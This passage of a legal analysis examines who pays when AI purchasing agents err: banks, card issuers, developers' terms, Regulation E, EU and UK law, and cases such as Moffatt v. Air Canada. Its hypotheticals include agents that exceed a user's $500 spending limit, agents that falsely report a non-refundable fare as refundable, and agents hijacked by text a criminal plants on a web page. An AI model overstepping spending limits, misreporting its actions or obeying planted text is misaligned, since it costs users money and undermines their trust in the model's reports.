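Even if the airline can hold the user to the ticket, the user can still ask the bank or card issuer to return the $640. In the US, payment law mainly protects consumers from payments they didn't permit. It does much less for people who permitted a payment and got the wrong thing. The likely result therefore depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
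|---|---|---|
| **Mistake:** the user lets the agent buy a ticket, and it picks the non-refundable fare | The user probably bears the $640 | The user probably bears the $640 |
| **Breached limit:** the user tells the agent to spend at most $500, and it spends $640 | The user probably bears it, unless the bank had agreed to enforce the limit | The user probably bears it, though courts have more room to disagree |
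| **Hijacking:** text planted by a criminal makes the agent send the criminal $640 | The bank should probably refund most or all of it, but has arguments against doing so | The issuer should probably refund at least $590 |

These are predictions. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers say agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. A mistake is also hard to distinguish from a breached limit, because an instruction to buy only refundable fares is itself a limit. The bank normally sees only a $640 payment to an airline, not the customer's instructions.

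### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases and most online transfers. Regulation E contains the detailed rules. A transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

1. a person other than the consumer initiated it;
2. that person had no actual authority to do so; and
3. the consumer received no benefit from it.

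The $640 ticket probably fails this test, because the user had sent the agent to buy a flight and received a seat on one. A payment to a criminal is much more likely to pass. In that case, the user's maximum loss depends on how quickly they report it:

| When the user reports the theft | The most the user can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that a card or login was lost or stolen | $50 |
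| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Also everything the thief takes between the 60th day and the report, if earlier notice would have stopped it |

Suppose a thief steals a user's bank login and takes $640. If the user reports the theft the next day, they lose $50 and the bank covers the other $590. If the user knows about the theft but waits two weeks to report it, and the thief takes another $900 at the end of those two weeks, the user can lose $500 of the $1,540. The $50 and $500 limits apply to lost or stolen means of access, so a user whose agent was fooled, but whose login nobody stole, may owe nothing if they report the payment in time.

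The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. It normally has ten business days to investigate, and can take longer if it credits the account in the meantime.

An important exception covers transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access to the account (an "access device"). These transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave. For example, if a father lends his daughter a debit card to buy a $40 textbook and she spends $640 on concert tickets, he is liable for the full $640. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) counts a username and password as an access device, so logging an agent in to a bank account could count as giving it access.

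The exception doesn't cover someone who obtained access through fraud or robbery.

### Whether software counts as a person

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, such as a company, so software is not a person. The exception for payments made by a person to whom the user furnished their login therefore seems not to apply when the user gave it to an AI agent. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it, and a user can't easily argue that the agent is a person under this requirement but not under the exception.

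If the agent isn't a person, somebody else must have initiated the payment, and that could be the user, with the agent as a tool. This is mostly the view in contract law, and the Ninth Circuit took it in Amazon's case against Perplexity. On this view, nobody other than the user was involved, so the payment can't be unauthorised.

Another possibility is that the developer initiated the payment. The developer is a company and therefore counts as a person, but a user who gave the developer's service a bank login has furnished access, as the father did. The user would have a stronger claim if the developer had caused the payment without ever receiving the login or card details, which could happen with a wallet that hides the card from the agent. But if the wallet also makes the user approve every purchase, the bank can easily answer that the user authorized the payment.

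When an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its limits, then, the status of software changes the reasoning more than the result. It matters more when a criminal hijacks the agent. If the criminal copies the login and uses it directly, the case is fairly simple, because the user never gave the criminal access. The case is harder if the criminal plants text that leads the agent to send the payment. The bank could argue that the agent, or the developer behind it, made the transfer with access that the user had provided. The user would answer that the criminal made it, using the agent much as a thief uses a stolen card. The user's argument seems stronger, since the exception concerns people the consumer chose to trust.

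The bank might also compare the agent to a customer who falls for a scam. US banks generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer sent it, even if a criminal lied about what it was for. If the agent is only the user's tool, the bank could say that deceiving the agent amounts to deceiving the user. But unlike a scam victim, who decides to send the money, this user made no decision about the payment.

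Lawyers and bankers have drawn different conclusions. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned banks that agents could "dramatically increase" their liability. The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, argues in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that the limits on consumers' losses may not apply, so customers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Even if the association is right about the law, banks' costs could still rise sharply, because banks must investigate each complaint and carry the burden of proof.

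The Act doesn't protect a bakery's business account, because it covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. State commercial law applies instead. It generally lets a bank debit a business's account for a payment if the two had agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. An agent with the right login would often satisfy such a procedure.

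### Credit cards and chargebacks

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The major card networks have voluntarily reduced this to zero for both credit and debit cards, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The issuer has to prove authority, and state law largely determines what counts as it, so the doctrine of apparent authority applies here too.

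One precedent closely resembles a case in which an agent exceeds the user's spending limit. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and authorized charges of up to $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The cardholder had written to American Express asking it not to let the charges exceed $1,000. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 cap did not apply, because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card.

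A court that followed this decision would probably make the user pay when an agent spends $640 despite a $500 limit. But it is an old state decision about a human borrower, and issuers can enforce a digital spending cap now much more easily than they could act on a letter in 1978. If an issuer offers such a cap and then lets a larger payment through, the user has a good complaint against the issuer for failing to enforce it.

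A cardholder can also benefit indirectly. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account. The court held that the cardholder could not claim unauthorised use. A ticket in the user's name is a more obvious benefit, even if the user wanted one with better conditions.

Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute billing errors, usually in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. They can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Billing errors include:

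- charges that nobody with authority made;
- wrong amounts and arithmetical mistakes;
- refunds that the merchant owes but has not credited; and
- goods or services that the consumer did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed.

The $640 ticket fits none of these well, because the airline charged the advertised price and delivered the ticket it had described. A separate rule lets cardholders bring some of their claims against a merchant to the card issuer, but this user has no good claim against the airline.

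A chargeback reverses a card payment under the card networks' rules. The issuer takes the money back through the merchant's bank, and the merchant can contest it. The issuer has to select a reason, such as fraud, a duplicate charge or goods that differ from their description. An agent's wrong choice isn't a standard reason, and the user couldn't truthfully claim fraud after letting the agent use the card. If the airline's system had wrongly labeled the fare as refundable, the user could credibly say that the ticket was not as described. OpenAI's promise to preserve card protections for eligible disputes therefore probably doesn't help when the mistake is the agent's own.

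A successful chargeback would also make the airline pay for a mistake it did not cause. If this happened often, more merchants might ban agents, as United Airlines has.

Some agents may use payment methods that lack these protections. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that developers are building ways to pay outside the card networks, including with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. An agent told to find the lowest price might choose such a method to avoid card fees, leaving the user with no one to ask for a chargeback.

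### The banks' blocks and new terms

In October 2026 several large US banks were limiting access to customer accounts by other companies' AI agents. *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions* (Chastain, 2026) names Bank of America, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that banks had detected agents entering accounts, and even trying to make transactions, in breach of the banks' policies. Like merchants, banks can block only the agents they recognise.

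Banks changed their terms in November. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now tell customers that they are liable for what agents do with their accounts. Wells Fargo's change took effect on 24 November and affects millions of customers, according to a Wired report cited in *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026). Colliander notes that the banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

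In its customer notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo says that requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" and reserves the right to block such tools. The agreement itself uses stronger language. According to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, the new Section 15 provides that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". It also states in capitals that customers use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK" and makes them solely responsible for monitoring their agents.

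Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Under the May version of its agreement, a customer authorises everything a human delegate does, including transactions "you did not want or intend". The next sentence makes the customer solely responsible "unless prohibited by applicable law", and that exception is important for consumers.

The November notice also makes customers responsible for what anyone they let into their accounts does there, including through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. If the bank's assistant misunderstood that person's instruction, the bank could use this term to argue that the customer should pay, even though the bank supplied the software.

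### Whether the terms hold

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars contracts from taking away the rights it gives consumers. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, no agreement can make a consumer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows.

Under the commentary, a consumer's carelessness also can't increase their liability, even if they wrote their PIN on their debit card. A bank therefore can't refuse to refund a theft just because connecting an agent was unwise, and the words "at your own risk" don't change this.

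The banks' best argument is that their new terms waive no rights, because the Act protects consumers only from unauthorized transfers and the terms record that the customer gave the agent authority. This is probably correct for mistakes, but in that case the terms make little difference, since the user would most likely have borne the $640 without them.

The answer is much weaker for hijackings. Read literally, the Wells Fargo term treats a payment as authorised by the customer even when a criminal's planted text caused it. A bank that relied on the term would be using its own wording in place of the proof of authority that the Act requires. A court or arbitrator should refuse to apply the term to a transfer that is unauthorised under the Act.

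The terms could matter most when an agent breaches a limit, because a bank could use them to show that the customer knew the bank treated an agent's access as all or nothing. Customers would do better to set limits the bank can enforce, such as by using a separate account with $500 in it. They can also end an agent's authority by telling the bank, which would make the agent's later transfers unauthorised. Disconnecting the agent in the developer's app may not count as telling the bank.

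Even an unenforceable term can cost customers money. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) says the new terms make customers "fully liable" for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. A customer who believes this may not report a hijacking, and a long delay can increase the customer's share of later losses. Disputes may also produce few public rulings. The May version of the Wells Fargo agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions, so a customer with a $640 complaint would usually have to pursue it alone.

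### The banks' case

The Consumer Bankers Association bases its paper on a meeting it held in autumn 2025 with banks, technology companies, merchants, regulators and consumer advocates. The association expects customers to turn to their banks when agents go wrong, whoever is at fault, and expects complaints to increase as the number of payments grows. Some participants argued that banks should not be liable for AI-related incidents if they didn't know that a third party was using an agent.

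The banks' most convincing argument is that they may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). A bank that had to refund agents' mistakes would need to judge, for example, whether the user really wanted a refundable fare. It would also attract claims from people who had simply changed their minds.

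Banks, too, could lose much or all of what they earn on these purchases if they refunded agents' mistakes. Suppose a bank earns 50 cents on a $640 debit purchase, roughly what federal fee caps have allowed large US banks. If it refunded every wrong ticket in full, a single refund would use up its income from 1,280 purchases. An agent that gets 99% of bookings right makes almost 13 mistakes in that many. Credit card issuers usually earn considerably more. At a fee of 2%, the issuer would receive $12.80 per booking, and refunding that agent's mistakes would take an average of $6.40, or half the fee.

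This argument is much less persuasive about hijackings. The law has long made banks bear most losses from stolen cards, even when the customer was careless. Banks also already check for suspicious payments and can block an account within seconds. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 Act with giving people the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Customers might need similar confidence before they let an agent pay their bills.

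Banks also have commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, Daniela Hawkins of the consulting firm Capco says customers may start opening an AI agent instead of their bank's app. Blocking outside agents may both prevent fraud and protect the bank's own assistant from competition.

The association thinks new legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry consider private rules that bind developers, merchants and banks, as card networks' rules now bind their members. It may be hard to agree on who should pay. Digital Transactions reported on a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium that asked fraud and risk leaders who is responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. The AI provider was named by 39%, the customer by 20%, the merchant by 14% and the bank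 by 11%.

### The regulators' review

Regulators began asking about these terms within weeks. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were paying more attention to how banks assign liability. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access. The examination does not establish that the banks broke the law.

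In July, California had already opened an agency for such work, the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which includes the state's financial regulator and is led by Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. On 31 August Chopra announced that the agency would investigate whether businesses were using AI to undermine established consumer protections, according to Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026). Since January, the financial regulator has also been able to act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by the banks it licenses, according to the California Bankers Association.

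That power may not apply to the banks that changed their terms. Wells Fargo, Citi, PNC and Citizens operate mainly as national banks, which a federal agency licenses and supervises. A state can still enforce some consumer laws against them in court, but it can't inspect them as freely as it can a bank with a California licence.

Whether the terms are unfair is also a close question. A practice is generally unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Customers can avoid losses from an agent's mistakes by keeping the agent out of their bank accounts, at least while agents remain optional, but they can hardly detect text that a criminal has hidden on a web page to hijack the agent. A regulator would therefore have a stronger case against applying the terms to hijackings than against the terms as a whole. It could also argue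 that wording which implies customers have no rights is deceptive, even if the bank never enforces it.

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, writes that federal banking agencies spent the year putting AI agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. In June, Representative Bill Foster also expressed concern about the lack of legal certainty when an agent sends a payment incorrectly, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

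### American Express, Robinhood and proof of what the user wanted

American Express has chosen to take on some of the risk that other companies refuse. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which extends the company's safeguards to purchases made by agents. The protection accompanies ACE, a system that lets agents pay with Amex cards and is meant to ensure that each purchase matches what the user verifiably intended.

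This protection would add little if it covered only fraud, because cardholders are already protected against that. Refunding an honest mistake, such as buying the wrong fare, would go well beyond what the law requires. Cardholders would also need to check whether the protection applies to every agent or only to those that use ACE, since an agent paying with a card saved in an airline account might bypass ACE.

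Robinhood's terms are nearly the opposite, holding card customers responsible for what their agents buy. Customers would probably have similar liability for an agent's mistakes without these terms. The terms can't remove the $50 cap on a customer's liability if a criminal uses the card without authority. Customers have less protection in a trading account, because Regulation E generally doesn't cover payments whose main purpose is to buy or sell regulated securities. A customer whose agent buys the wrong shares therefore can't use the Regulation E process to recover the price.

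A better record of the user's instructions could settle some disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. One mandate can state what the agent may buy and on what conditions, and another can record the basket the user approved. Visa and Mastercard are building their own tools for agents. Spending caps and merchant restrictions are planned for ChatGPT, and Visa could enforce them before any money moves.

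In the flight example, a mandate might read "refundable fare, at most $700". The network could easily enforce the price limit, but it could not enforce the refund condition if the payment message contained only the amount and the merchant's name. The airline would also have to send the fare conditions in a form that software can compare with the mandate, which airlines could do.

Such records wouldn't always help the user. A mandate for "any flight to Chicago under $700" would show that the agent followed its instructions when it bought the non-refundable ticket. Even proof that the agent broke its instructions would not make the payment unauthorised under Regulation E if the user had given the agent access. The networks would have to add a chargeback reason for purchases that don't match the mandate, and decide whether the merchant, the developer or the issuer pays.

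### Payment law in the EU and the UK

The outcome for the $640 ticket is roughly the same under European payment law. A bank must refund unauthorised payments, normally by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss in the EU and £35 in the UK, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it, even if the purchase was a poor one.

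The main difference from the US is how the rules treat gross negligence. European customers have to take reasonable care of their security details, and a bank could argue that giving a full login to an unknown agent was grossly negligent. If that argument succeeded, the customer could bear the entire loss from a hijacking. In the US, Regulation E's liability caps would still apply even if the customer had written the PIN on the debit card.

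Banks in the EU and UK must usually check online payments with two separate factors, such as a password and a phone. If a bank skips a required check, the customer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. The user must therefore step in before many of an agent's purchases go through, but someone who approves the $640 payment without seeing the refund conditions has still authorised it.

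European customers can also reclaim some payments they did authorise. They have eight weeks to ask for a refund if the merchant initiated the payment, they had not agreed to an exact amount, and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This might help when an agent agrees to an open-ended charge, such as a hotel's bill for extras. It won't help with the flight, because the agent accepted the $640 price.

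UK credit card issuers also share the merchant's liability for misrepresentation and breach of contract on many purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. The user could claim from the issuer if the airline had described the fare wrongly, but not if the agent misread an accurate description. UK banks must reimburse many scam victims who sent the money themselves, so whether the scammer deceived the customer or the agent may matter less in the UK than in the US.

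## When the company behind the agent must pay

If the airline keeps the $640 and the card issuer won't refund it, the user can still try to recover it from the company behind the agent. The deployer is usually easier to hold responsible than the developer, because the customer dealt directly with the deployer and relied on its agent. The developer's terms also cap what users can recover, and even without a cap, courts are reluctant to compensate people for lost money when nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

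### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case against a deployer involved the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In 2022 Jake Moffatt had to fly from British Columbia to Toronto after a grandmother's death, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt didn't open the link, paid the full fare and later asked for the difference, which Air Canada refused to pay.

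Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears claims of up to C$5,000. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of the site.

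Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by a Canadian technology lawyer, lists the elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a business serving a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
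3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.
5. The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, as reported in CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

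The Air Canada decision carries little weight as precedent. In *Air Canada’s Chatbot case*, Bridges (2024) likens the Civil Resolution Tribunal to a small claims court, and no other court has to follow its decision. The tribunal describes its members as independent decision-makers, although they must follow rulings of the province's Court of Appeal. The evidence was also limited. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, and Barry Sookman suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it trained and tested the system. It also didn't seem to rely on any website terms disclaiming liability. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the airline had not used AI to build the chatbot. The case therefore offers little guidance on how careful a company must be with a language model.

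Its main principle is older and more secure. Sookman cites a US appeals court that held an insurance company to a policy its computer had renewed. A court would probably treat an airline's AI agent the same way. If the agent sold someone a non-refundable ticket and reported it as refundable, the passenger's claim would be at least as strong as Moffatt's, because the airline's software would have made the sale as well as the false statement. The airline might answer that its confirmation email stated the correct conditions.

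People also need an inexpensive way to bring such claims. In August 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled that the tribunal can hear compensation claims about flight disputes, disagreeing with a lower court.

### Mobley v. Workday

Many companies that deploy agents buy them from a vendor, and a person harmed by an agent may want to sue that vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

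US laws against job discrimination count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, meaning a person or company acting on its behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday was an agent in this sense. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on the software's discriminatory effects. In Lin's view, the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, so it did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

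A representative normally works under the control of whoever it represents, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers still have enough control, since they can reconfigure the software, audit its results, override individual decisions or end the contract. Chang would exclude vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database that doesn't score applicants. A vendor can still count as a representative if its contract calls it an independent contractor, because courts look at the actual relationship. That could matter for AI companies whose contracts use similar language. xAI's terms for businesses, for example, deny any agency relationship between xAI and its customers, according to Loyal Agents, which compares AI companies' terms.

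In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under that law, a vendor is liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not the employer is also liable. All of these rulings concern which claims may proceed, and no court has found that Workday discriminated.

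The theory would help a misled traveller much less than a rejected job applicant. Mobley could point to the words "any agent" in a statute, but ordinary contract law has no equivalent. A representative is generally liable for its own negligence, so a traveller could try to sue the vendor of a travel site's agent on that basis. The traveller would face much the same obstacles as someone suing a developer.

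A traveller will usually find it simpler to claim from the travel site and leave the site to recover the money from its vendor. Frankfurt Kurnit expects many early disputes to be between businesses and vendors. Businesses can ask vendors to cover losses from unauthorised actions, and vendors may cap their liability or require the business to keep a person involved in the process, but these terms don't bind the traveller.

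### What the developers' terms say

The user of a personal agent such as a dot normally has a contract with the developer and no deployer to sue. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both provide the service "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and limit the company's liability.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work | The user must evaluate output before using it, and uses it at their own risk | The user is responsible for all "Actions", which may not "operate as you intended" |
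| Losses excluded | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost data | Direct as well as indirect losses |
| Most the company will pay | The last 12 months' fees for the service or $100, whichever is greater | The last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Claims by outsiders | Business users must cover OpenAI's costs | All users must cover Anthropic's costs |

All of these terms apply only as far as the law allows. Loyal Agents reports a similar cap, also with a $100 minimum, in xAI's consumer terms. It found no clause expressly stating that the software is not the user's legal representative, but the terms forbid "high-stakes automated decisions" about matters such as safety or legal rights.

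For someone who has subscribed for a full year, the caps work out as follows:

| Monthly fee | OpenAI's cap | Anthropic's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $100 |
| $20 | $240 | $120 |
| $100 | $1,200 | $600 |
| $200 | $2,400 | $1,200 |

A subscriber who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 of the $640 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. To recover anything, the user must still show that the developer is liable. OpenAI could argue that it owes nothing because the ticket was a consequential loss, meaning a further loss beyond the reduced value of the service. The user would answer that when a booking service books the wrong fare, the wasted fare is a direct loss. The user's argument seems better, although a court might think that the user bought general-purpose software rather than a booking service.

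OpenAI's main terms refer to "output" and have no separate clause on an agent's actions. A user could argue that a disclaimer about relying on output fits poorly when an agent buys a ticket without giving the user anything to evaluate. Anthropic's terms prevent this argument by explicitly covering actions, and they advise users not to rely on any action without independently confirming that it is accurate.

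The clause on outsiders' claims could surprise consumers. Suppose someone's Claude agent removes a stranger from a gym waitlist, as happened in Australia, and the stranger sues Anthropic. The terms don't bind the stranger, but Anthropic could ask its customer to pay the damages and legal fees. OpenAI's consumer customers don't agree to this, but its business customers, such as a bakery, do.

OpenAI also requires arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court, and bars class actions. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them in batches of up to 50. The most useful exception for a $640 claim is small claims court, where users can still sue and generally don't need a lawyer.

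### When consumer law overrides the terms

California law governs OpenAI's terms for US consumers. It prevents companies from using a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and courts generally won't enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence. The state's main consumer protection statute also bars waivers of the rights it gives buyers. A developer that knowingly advertised a false capability probably couldn't rely on its liability cap. But California allows many limits on liability for ordinary carelessness, unless a court finds them unconscionable, so the cap may well be enforceable when an agent misreads a fare.

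Consumers in Europe have stronger protection, and OpenAI has separate terms for them. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. The directive's list of potentially unfair terms includes those that exclude a consumer's rights when a company performs badly or that force the consumer into arbitration. Another directive requires digital services to match their description and to work as consumers can reasonably expect. If a service doesn't, the consumer can have it fixed, pay less or cancel. A partial refund of a $20 subscription wouldn't cover the $640, so the consumer would also need damages, and whether those are available depends on national law.

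The UK has similar rules in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. A company that provides a service has to use reasonable care and skill, and it can't limit its liability to less than the price the consumer paid. That minimum is small for a cheap subscription, but any limit must also be fair. Coyle expects most AI purchasing errors to count as poor performance under the Act. The usual remedies are then repair, repeat performance or a lower price, which Coyle thinks are often inadequate for expensive or irreversible transactions. If an agent booked the wrong flight, for example, repeat performance would mean booking another one, which the user would presumably have to pay for.

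A UK user may have a better claim if the agent's advice was biased. Coyle gives the example of an agent that chooses a more expensive subscription and presents it as what the user requested. This could be fraud if the company knew that its system predictably favoured choices that earned the company more money, though Coyle expects such cases to be rare and hard to prove. More often, the user would have to claim negligent or innocent misrepresentation.

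### Negligence, step by step

If the cap doesn't apply, the user has to prove four things to win a negligence claim: the company owed them a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable care, that failure caused their loss, and the loss is of a kind that the law compensates.

Carelessness is partly a matter of cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

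B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Imagine that an agent picks a wrong $640 fare in one booking out of a hundred. Opening the fare conditions before every payment would cost the developer five cents per booking and prevent half of these errors. In this case, five cents of computation would prevent an average loss of 0.005 × $640 = $3.20, so leaving out the step looks careless. If the developer already takes this step and the agent still errs once in a thousand bookings, the user will have trouble naming a precaution that the developer should have taken.

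Proving the developer's fault is difficult because the developer has the test results, while the user usually has evidence of only one mistake. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case over false statements from ChatGPT, OpenAI won partly because the plaintiff had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. But the law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. This comparison fits an agent that buys a ticket after the user told it not to buy anything better than it fits one that misreads a confusing fare table.

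Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care to change quickly as industry practice matures. Some careful developers already test how often their agents disobey instructions, and courts may later treat this testing as the minimum.

The developer will probably argue that the user caused the loss. If the approval screen said "non-refundable" and the user approved the purchase anyway, a court might find the user partly at fault. In states like California that reduce damages by the user's share of fault, a user who was 25% at fault would recover $480 of the $640.

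The claim most likely fails because the $640 is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. Under the economic loss rule, US courts generally won't award such losses in negligence. One reason is that a single careless act can cost a great many people money, with no obvious limit. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence without injury or property damage. Another reason is that people with a contract can agree in advance on who bears such losses. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the same court refused a negligence claim against a bank over its handling of a borrower's request to modify a loan, because the claim arose from the loan contract. A developer would cite both decisions against the user.

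The result can seem arbitrary. Suppose an agent that controls a home's heating misreads an instruction and turns the heating off in January. A pipe bursts, causing $640 of damage. The carelessness and the sum may be the same as with the flight, but this is property damage, which negligence law readily compensates. If the water also ruins a neighbour's ceiling, the neighbour can sue without having agreed to the developer's terms. An agent that reorders the wrong medicine and makes someone ill would expose its developer to a similar claim.

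The false report may let the booking agent's user recover the loss despite the economic loss rule, because negligent misrepresentation can cover pure economic loss, as it did in Moffatt's case. The user had no reason to cancel after the agent reported that it had booked a refundable fare. If the airline allowed free cancellation for 24 hours, the report cost the user the whole $640. The developer would reply that it had warned the user in its terms not to rely on unchecked output, a defence that Air Canada apparently never raised. US courts also disagree about who can bring such claims. Still, negligent misrepresentation is probably the user's best argument in negligence, and it would be stronger if the developer knew that its agent often reported success without checking.

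### Whether an agent is a defective product

Product liability could spare a user from having to prove that the company was careless, because US manufacturers can be strictly liable for defective products that cause injury or property damage. The law developed around physical objects, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over her son's death against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but only where the claims concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed.

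If a court treats an agent as a product, the user has to identify a defect. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that plaintiffs could object to missing guardrails, a lack of human approval for high-stakes actions or too little testing against foreseeable misuse. They could also claim that the developer failed to warn about the agent's limits. The court would then ask whether a safer design was feasible, much as it would in a negligence case. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful.

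Treating the agent as a product wouldn't help the $640 claim, because the economic loss rule also applies in product liability. A claim for deleted photographs is less certain to fail. The photographs are worth something to their owner even if nobody would buy them, and US courts have disagreed about whether losing data counts as property damage.

### The new EU rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. This includes software that runs in the cloud, so a developer can't avoid liability by keeping the agent on its own servers. An older agent may come under the new rules if its developer substantially changes it after that date. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

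A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, which depends partly on how the manufacturer presents it. The claimant must also show damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier:

- **Disclosure.** If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
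- **Obvious malfunction.** The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, it can be enough to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption, but it can't use contract terms to limit its liability under the directive. The limits concern the kinds of loss:

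| What the agent's mistake costs | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| $640 for a non-refundable ticket | No, it is pure economic loss |
| Family photographs, with no other copy | Yes, as destroyed personal data |
| Family photographs that the user can restore for free | Probably no loss to compensate |
| A bakery's accounts | No, because the data is for professional use |
| Water damage at home after the agent turns off the heating | Yes, as property damage |
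| Illness after the agent orders the wrong medicine | Yes, as personal injury |

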